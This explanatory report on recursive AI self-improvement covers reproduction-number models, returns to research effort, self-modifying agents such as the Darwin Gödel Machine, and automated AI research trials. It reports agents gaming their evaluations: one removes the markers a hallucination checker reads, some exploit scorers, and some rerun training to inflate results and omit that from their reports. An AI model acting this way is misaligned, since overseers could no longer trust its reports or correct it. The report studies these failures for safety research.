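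Even with R below 1, software progress could be too fast for laws and company boards to follow. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that on the day AI takes over all the research at a company, software progress would become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. This jump doesn't depend on R, though progress would slow afterwards if R were below 1.

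The delay also limits how fast amplification can get, because λ cannot exceed ln R/τ however large v becomes. At an R of 1.2, a lead takes almost four development cycles to double, which is about two years with six-month cycles and about one year with three-month cycles. Lengthening the cycle therefore slows the process without changing R.

Burtsev ran the model with no feedback and then with four values of a. He set the pace so that, without feedback, human-level AI would arrive after 24 years, in line with expert surveys that put it around 2050. He chose the positions of human-level AI and superintelligence on his scale for illustration. Many forecasters now expect both much sooner, so the comparison between the rows matters more than the dates. The second column follows from his formula for R.

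| Recursive gain, a | Highest R reached | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Only the last row shows a hard takeoff, with a little over five months between human-level AI and superintelligence. But even feedback too weak to bring R close to 1 makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. When a is 3, R exceeds 1 only temporarily and falls back below it well before human-level AI, but the head start gained during that period remains.

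R eventually falls in every row because Burtsev assumes that a given approach to AI has a limit and that σ rises steeply near it. The same assumption keeps the takeoff in the last row from continuing forever. He thinks a new kind of architecture could extend the limit and start another round of amplification.

### Laboratories that cross the boundary together

An improvement at one laboratory can raise productivity at another, because staff and ideas move between them, and Burtsev extends the model to allow for this. Suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and an improvement at any of them also produces an improvement a fifth as large at each of the other two. One unit of improvement then leads to 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 units in the next round, so the combined R is above 1 even though each laboratory's own R is well below it. When the laboratories differ, the calculation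 uses a table of how much improvement each laboratory produces at itself and at each of the others. The combined R is the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which improvements eventually multiply in each round.

A company could therefore truthfully report its own R as 0.7 while taking part in an explosion. A rule that applied a threshold to each company separately would miss the explosion.

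The example also bears on Hanson's argument that no single team controls the process, because its rivals would carry on. If one of the three laboratories stopped taking part, the combined R of the other two would be 0.9, back below the boundary. With four such laboratories, the total would start at 1.3, and losing one would lower it to 1.1, still above the boundary. Whether one company's pause matters to the field as a whole depends on how many other companies there are and how much they share.

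Burtsev compares three invented networks. In the first, closed laboratories with short development cycles share very little and take about six years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the second, organisations share freely but put in 20% less effort, and they take under three years. In the third, rival national blocs put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories but learn from one another slowly. They reach human-level AI first and then take about four and a half years. In these examples, openness shortens the dangerous interval more than extra effort does. Burtsev chose all the figures to illustrate the mechanism and did not base any on real companies or countries.

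### Returns to research effort

Economists have arrived at nearly the same boundary by adapting a model of invention that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it reads:

speed of progress = constant × Eᵖ × A¹⁻ᵝ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort, p is how strongly progress responds to having more researchers at the same time, and β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A, and the speed of progress is proportional to A¹⁺ᵖ⁻ᵝ. Growth accelerates if p is greater than β.

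The ratio p/β, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times the efficiency of a field's software doubles when the field doubles all the research it has ever done. Economists usually write this ratio as r, but they also use r for the exponent in the growth equation that made Yudkowsky's "keyhole" look wide. That exponent is 1 + p − β here, and it exceeds 1 exactly when p/β does.

The ratio is also the simplest form of Burtsev's R. In Jones's equation, β corresponds to σ, and p corresponds to χa once AI supplies all the effort. Burtsev adds the delay and the losses. A published estimate of returns to research effort can therefore serve as an estimate of R for a fully automated laboratory with no losses.

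Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from the historical record that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated how quickly progress might then accelerate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They used estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, which average 1.40 for p and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

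That calculation treats many weaker AI researchers as equal to a few better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this view enough first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This resembles Yudkowsky's point that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human. Tadepalli therefore separates two ways AI can improve. Efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

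An explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the company can run more and more AI researchers, but they all wait for people to finish the tasks that AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks. The returns to each kind of improvement must therefore exceed 1. The table gives the published estimates.

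| Source | What it estimates | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Returns with computing for experiments held fixed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Returns in three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Tadepalli | Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Every central estimate is above 1, but five of the six ranges include values below 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, and an explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

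The estimates might also be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some gains that researchers credited to better software may have needed bigger computers. Returns on a fixed stock of chips would then be lower. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements in later stages of training and in the tools that models use. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of people publishing papers in each field as a proxy for research effort, and that number is only loosely related to how much work was done.

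### How far today's AI is from the boundary

Most of these figures describe a laboratory in which AI does all the research. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider how strong the loop is before that point. Their July note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a longer paper. They say the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

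The paper, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), includes a rough calculation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. In recent years efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled annually, which implies returns of about 1. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 6.5 points also multiplies research effort by about 2.7, which is roughly 15% more effort for every point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

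Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that they got about four times as much done with Claude as without it. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. The index rose 16 points over the same period, which gives a productivity gain of about 9% per point. On these figures R is a little under 0.6.

That may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than engineers' work. But 9% is an average over all 16 points, and the authors think the benefit of each point has been growing. If most of the gain came recently, the current figure could be well above the average. For example, if research effort had doubled over the last four points, the increase would be 19% per point, which is past the threshold. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer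 systems are probably approaching it.

### What could hold R down

AI research involves testing algorithms as well as thinking of them, and tests use chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the returns by a fraction, the weight of thinking relative to experiments. If that fraction were a half, returns of 2 would become returns of 1. Their formula assumes that more thought can always make up for some of the missing experiments, for example through more careful choice of which ones to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested how far this substitution can go, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

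The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If a test must grow in proportion to the biggest training runs to be useful, then according to Chan and colleagues the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. More efficient software would not help, because it reduces the computing power needed for the test and the training run by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict a good deal from very small models, and AI might learn to predict more. Cunningham and colleagues add that past improvements may have worked best at large scale because companies kept building larger computers and looked for methods to suit them. With a fixed number of chips, companies might find methods that suit small computers.

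Training time is part of τ. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more, yet the ninth doubling in their calculation would have to take about two weeks. A laboratory that needed a new three-month run for each doubling could not achieve this. Eth and Davidson expect workarounds, and *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. A laboratory can also keep improving a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Davidson and Houlden added a version of their model in which faster training uses up some of the software gains. They still concluded that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now, and possibly ten times, but not thirty times without a new paradigm.

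σ or β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. METR saw a similar pattern when it paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept bringing returns. The result comes from one task, and later agents may find harder improvements, but it suggests that, for now, spending more on running agents soon stops contributing to the feedback loop.

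There may also be short bursts of acceleration. Some parts of an AI system have little room for improvement. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up the parts whose results are easy to check, such as code, before the parts that need judgement about what to try. Progress could then surge, then stall when the remaining parts held it back. R might also exceed 1 for research on algorithms while medicine and manufacturing carried on much as before, so the takeoff might not show up in economic statistics.

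### What anyone can measure

Burtsev says nobody has direct estimates of a or σ, or of how χ changes as AI improves. Outsiders know something about related quantities, and Cunningham and colleagues have listed what information companies could add. The table combines their findings with the figures for training time.

| Quantity | What outsiders know | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold | Computing used to train each model since 2024 |
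| Growth in staff | Two- to threefold a year at leading laboratories | Numbers of researchers and engineers, separately |
| Computing for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Spending by area and by year |
| Computing for AI agents that do research | No spending figures, but OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in coding agents' share within six months | Spending by area and by year |
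| Effect of a better model on research | Staff surveys | Trials that give some teams the newer model |
| Delay, τ | Training runs of three months or more | Time from one model to the next |

The first row is the most urgent. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing everything else would remove 24%. An explosion happens in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. But his model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for training and experiments. If experiments are the constraint, even a precise efficiency rate would not settle whether an explosion occurs.

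The figure companies publish most readily is labour uplift, meaning how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. A single uplift figure isn't enough to calculate the recursive gain, a, because a is a slope and finding it requires the uplift from at least two models and the difference in ability between them. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa tries to estimate uplift without asking staff how much faster they feel. He argues that it is plausibly more than double, since Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In another note, Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity for signs of a faster pace.

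Whether AI progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The ratings are logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. A company could therefore choose whichever scale supported its claim about whether AI was accelerating. Burtsev's definition makes this harder because it ties ability to the cost of a fixed set of tasks, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and keep them fixed as the research changes.

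Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would show whether managers think a shortage of chips or of researchers is slowing them down, and a company could repeat the survey with every new model. The combined R for several laboratories is harder to calculate, because it depends on how much each gains from the others and no company can see its rivals' research. Chan and colleagues want governments to require all the leading developers to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. Only someone who had all of those reports could calculate the combined R.

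## Systems allowed to improve themselves or other AI

Before a team lets an AI change itself, the team has to decide which changes the AI may keep. Yudkowsky's counter limited how many improvements a system could make before somebody looked at it, but didn't test whether the improvements were good. Other researchers have built their designs around an acceptance rule, which sets the conditions a change must meet before the system may keep it.

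### Proof before change

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has the strictest rule for changing itself. It rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

Schmidhuber described the parts briefly in *2006* (2007), a history of AI. The machine's original software includes axioms about its hardware, its own code and whatever is known of its surroundings. It also includes a goal, which the user supplies as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. A program called the proof searcher works systematically through pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. It stops when a proof establishes that:

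expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

The machine then carries out the rewrite.

Because of the right-hand side, a rewrite that beats the present code still fails if searching for longer is expected to give a better result. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite that passes is globally optimal, because the machine has already proved that looking for an alternative is not worthwhile.

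The rule has two gaps as a safeguard. A proof protects only against changes that lower the machine's utility as the user defined it. If that definition leaves out something people care about, a correct proof can justify a harmful rewrite. The machine is also allowed to rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, which enforces the rule. If it proved that it would do better without the proof searcher, it would delete the searcher.

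In practice, a Gödel machine would probably never find the proof it needs to rewrite itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI programmer that might benefit from a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the AI in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a model with billions of weights will respond. The abstract of *Gödel Machines* promises speed-ups only where their usefulness "is provable at all". Without a proof, the machine runs its original code forever, which is safe but not very useful.

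Schmidhuber argued that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find one either. That may be true of provably useful rewrites, but engineers constantly make useful changes that they could never have proved would help.

### Test scores instead of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, uses experiments instead of proofs. It changes a coding agent and then tests the result on programming problems. The agent is a language model together with the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The system changes only this code, not the model's weights. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

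An archive holds every version that the system keeps. It begins with the first agent alone, and each round adds at most one more:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test performance and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
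4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, as a check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a longer test.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The acceptance rule in the last step doesn't require a child to beat its parent. The child's score affects only how often it becomes a parent itself. The researchers wanted to keep changes that look bad at first but lead to better agents later. In one experiment, the lineage that produced the best agent included two children that scored below their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

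The main experiment ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes to the agent were practical, such as viewing a few lines of a file at a time instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

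Zhang and colleagues also tried the best agents with other models and on tests they had not practised on:

| Where the agent practised | Where it was tested | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

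The second row matters most for a team deciding what to allow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tools, and a newer model benefited more from them than it did. A successor model gets improvements of this kind immediately, without a training run during which anyone could object.

To test whether self-improvement itself helped, the researchers ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications and never received an upgrade. This version improved at first but soon levelled off. So the upgraded agents were better at making upgrades. A reproduction number is meant to measure this feedback, but the experiment did not estimate one. Nobody knows whether the full version would have kept improving. The run took about two weeks, with two children in progress at a time, or roughly eight hours per child.

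The scores from the search are somewhat inflated. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to assess it during the search, but 30.7% of the full benchmark. Scores on small tests are noisy, so picking the highest of many tends to pick an agent that got lucky. A threshold based on such a loop's own running scores would therefore tend to be crossed early.

### What people kept out of reach

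The researchers chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not edit any of these. Each agent ran under a strict time limit in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limited its network access and kept it from altering the host computer. People monitored the scores and code changes, and the archive recorded each agent's ancestry so that people could go back to an earlier version.

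A system that writes Python could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its own model. Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training a model takes a lot of computing power and would have complicated the experiment. Expense was at least as important as caution in keeping the system from changing its model's weights, and it becomes a weaker safeguard as computing gets cheaper.

The researchers themselves decided to start the experiment. Their ethics statement says the work did not need approval from an institutional review board because it involved no human subjects. These boards protect people who take part in experiments, so they are not responsible for reviewing an experiment on a self-modifying program, whatever its risks to anyone else.

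Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour, but one agent cheated in a side experiment. They were using the loop to reduce hallucination, here meaning a model's false claims to have used a tool, such as a made-up log of passing tests. The scoring program caught these claims by looking for markers that genuine tool use left in the record. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the program detected no false claims and gave it a perfect score. The researchers could see what had happened because the archive contained the altered code.

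Yudkowsky had worried that a primitive AI might treat its improvements counter as a bug and delete it. In the hallucination experiment, an agent disabled a measurement because doing so raised its score. It didn't need to understand safety or want to escape. Fermi could trust his neutron counter partly because the pile had no way to alter it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which a self-modifying system cannot change one part of itself, and that part can evaluate and halt the rest. In the hallucination experiment, the protected part would have had to include both the code that wrote the markers and the code that read them.

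### Later machines

Newer systems have loosened some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 system Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable too, and its gains carry over between subjects. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how Live-SWE-agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task. This leaves no pause between versions for a person to look at the change.

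The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which ranks an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can rank highly if its descendants do well. A team watching for the switch moment wants to know whether a system is good at producing better systems, and this measure comes closer to that than a benchmark score does. But the descendants have to exist before anyone can measure their performance, so the team would have to run the self-improvement process to get a warning about it.

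It is also unclear how much these systems improve. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the software around a fixed model. Benchmark scores can rise, but the paper found the gains unreliable, costly and inconsistent when moved to new settings. It recommends checking that a change preserves what the agent could already do, because an average score can rise while particular skills disappear.

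### Research with a score to raise

Improving the harness does not change the model's weights. To change the weights, an AI has to do the kind of research that goes into a successor model. AI's clearest successes in this research so far have come on problems where a computer can score each attempt.

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. People set the starting code, the goal and the correctness checks. The model chooses what to rewrite, times the result and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

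Models have clearly become far better than people at this job. But Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training would speed up by far less than 52 times. Code that expert engineers have already tuned has less room for improvement. The gain also can't be repeated, because the next model would start from code that is already fast. The test shows that a model can run this part of the research loop unaided, but not how much this would speed up the whole loop.

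METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets closer to that by measuring people and models together. In this pilot, participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the test Yudkowsky proposed for Intel's engineers, in which only the tool changes. One script can't represent all of AI research, and the figure includes hours of human work but not computing costs. Even so, a laboratory could repeat the trial with every new model and see whether the speedup from one model to the next is growing.

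The AI company Prime Intellect had models try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Starting from 3,290 steps, Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. Half of that improvement came in the first day, and the rest took more than a week. The models combined ideas similar to those already in the literature, and none invented a fundamentally new method. Such combinations can still be useful if a laboratory's own researchers have not yet tried them.

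### The alignment project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious test, in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. People may someday have to train AIs that are cleverer than they are. To imitate this, researchers let a weak model teach a strong one and see how much of the strong model's ability survives the poor teaching. They score the result as follows:

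share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the best possible score is 80% and the student gets 75%, the student recovers three quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the score, and gave each agent a vague starting direction. The agents came up with the methods, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their results on a forum.

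The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. They could try anything and had many more hours, while the researchers were refining methods from earlier papers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. But a laboratory would have the same advantages if it automated its research, and it can run thousands of agents more easily than it can hire nine researchers.

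The agents depended on people for their separate starting directions. Without these, they soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. Results got worse when people gave more detailed guidance and prescribed a sequence of steps, because agents left to themselves would try an idea in a small test before committing to a large experiment.

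Outside the original setting, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system. Performance rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise, so in Burtsev's terms the surviving share of the gain was close to zero. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method poorly, and they tried only one, which had recovered 78% in the original setting. This failed transfer still matters more than the 97% for a decision about self-improvement, because a loop speeds up only if discoveries on small models also improve large ones.

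The agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Another, which was supposed to judge whether pieces of code were correct, ran them against tests and read off the results. The researchers found and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway.

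*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later system with more checks. Five agents work on a single failing, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users. Each writes a proposal, and a monitor must approve the code before it runs. A separate evaluator holds the test data, which the agents cannot access. Work stops after 48 hours or when progress levels off.

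This approach has worked on a large model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 propose fixes for an early version of Opus 4.8, and within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the model's safety gap. The version Anthropic released after its normal process had closed 72%. Four months after the disappointing trial on Sonnet 4, one Claude model had come close to matching Anthropic's staff at one stage of developing another. People still chose which failings to fix and which tests would show that they were fixed.

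### Choosing the next step

Much of research consists of deciding what to do next, often with no score to go by. Anthropic tested models on this using records of its own researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that wasted time. Each model was given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

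These were moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of those.

Neither figure shows who would do better over a whole project, but together they allow a rough estimate. Suppose researchers make a poor choice in a fraction q of cases, and that both percentages apply to Mythos Preview. Its overall share of wins would be:

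0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only when q is above 0.68, so Anthropic's researchers were still choosing better than the model unless they go wrong more than two thirds of the time. A random sample of moments would show whether they were, without any assumption about q, and the company could easily collect one for every new model.

The test has other limits. The models only had to suggest a step, not deal with its results, and a Claude model acted as judge. A researcher can also use the good suggestions and ignore the bad ones. A system with nobody in charge would have to act on all its own suggestions, including the choices on which it currently loses four times out of five.

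### Whole projects

Two studies in 2026 let AI agents act on their own ideas through an entire project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether a model could discover a training method as good as one that people had recently found. It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, as the method to match because the tested models had not seen the paper in training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that people supplied the general task, a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time for each model. The agents worked without internet access and chose the ideas, the experiments and when to stop.

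The best method, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI allowed for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. The models had repeatedly run nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, though their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the method's true score. A laboratory that used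 such reports to decide which changes to keep would fill its next model with techniques that do nothing, while believing it was making rapid progress.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, came closer but did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, which it did not mention in its account. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore lacked more than ideas, since they knew the answer but could not make it work. This is one task based on one paper, and Owen and Bye point out that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

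Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models can adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training set. The papers' authors wrote the questions for an agent without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. It chose its own hypotheses, data and methods, and drew its own conclusions. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

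They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The engineering, however, was almost faultless. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents even began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own.

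The agents lacked judgement about when to persist. They tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when they failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, went wrong in much the same ways.

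The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. But the study tested whether researchers can hand whole projects to agents and use the results, as many forecasts of recursive self-improvement assume, and found that in mid-2026 these researchers would not have used them.

A more encouraging finding for automation is that the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the complaints that the human experts later made. If AI can recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better research. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer was discerning or just rejected everything, because both papers deserved rejection. A useful reviewer must also accept good work, and running this one on a mixture of strong and weak papers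 by people would be an easy way to test whether it does.

Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, whereas Epoch AI's and Anthropic's agents, which had a score to raise, both gamed their tasks. Scores make automated research productive but also give agents something to game, so a laboratory that first automates the research it can score should expect cheating as well as progress.

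### Does progress need judgement?

How close this brings AI to improving itself depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. On that view, the models already have most of the skills they need. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories is this kind of scaling and fixing. If most of it is, their two rejected papers are weak evidence of how soon a self-improvement loop could start, and the 65% result on Opus 4.8 is much stronger evidence.

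People may be needed longest to create the benchmarks that score AI systems' work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how researchers and agents create benchmarks together and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at finding where research has cheated. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the main difficulty to move from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't exploit. A laboratory looking for a warning sign could therefore check whether its models can turn a vague question into a trustworthy test. Models that can do this no longer need people to supply the goals that every success so far has depended on.

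Companies are already letting AI help build other AI. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of Luna, a smaller model it later released, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The Decoder reported that Sol had worked from a fairly loose instruction. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of Sol's contribution in the 81-page document that OpenAI published about the safety of these models.

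## Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic uses a threshold for automated research to decide when models are helping too much to build their successors. The company crosses it if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The current wording is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary safety policy that took effect on 8 July. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold.

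### What has to double

Anthropic could meet the threshold by having models that can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. By the company's own account Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to that, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports. The argument in 2026 has therefore been about the alternative, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". It has three conditions:

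- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. This must also be twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity would not count.
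- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings two years' worth of ordinary progress. In its example, an ordinary year triples both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms, for a ninefold gain overall, so two years give an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach that gain in one year, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress. Doubling only the speed of software research would raise the overall rate of progress to one and a half times the old rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress, because output may not rise in proportion to input.

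### Earlier thresholds

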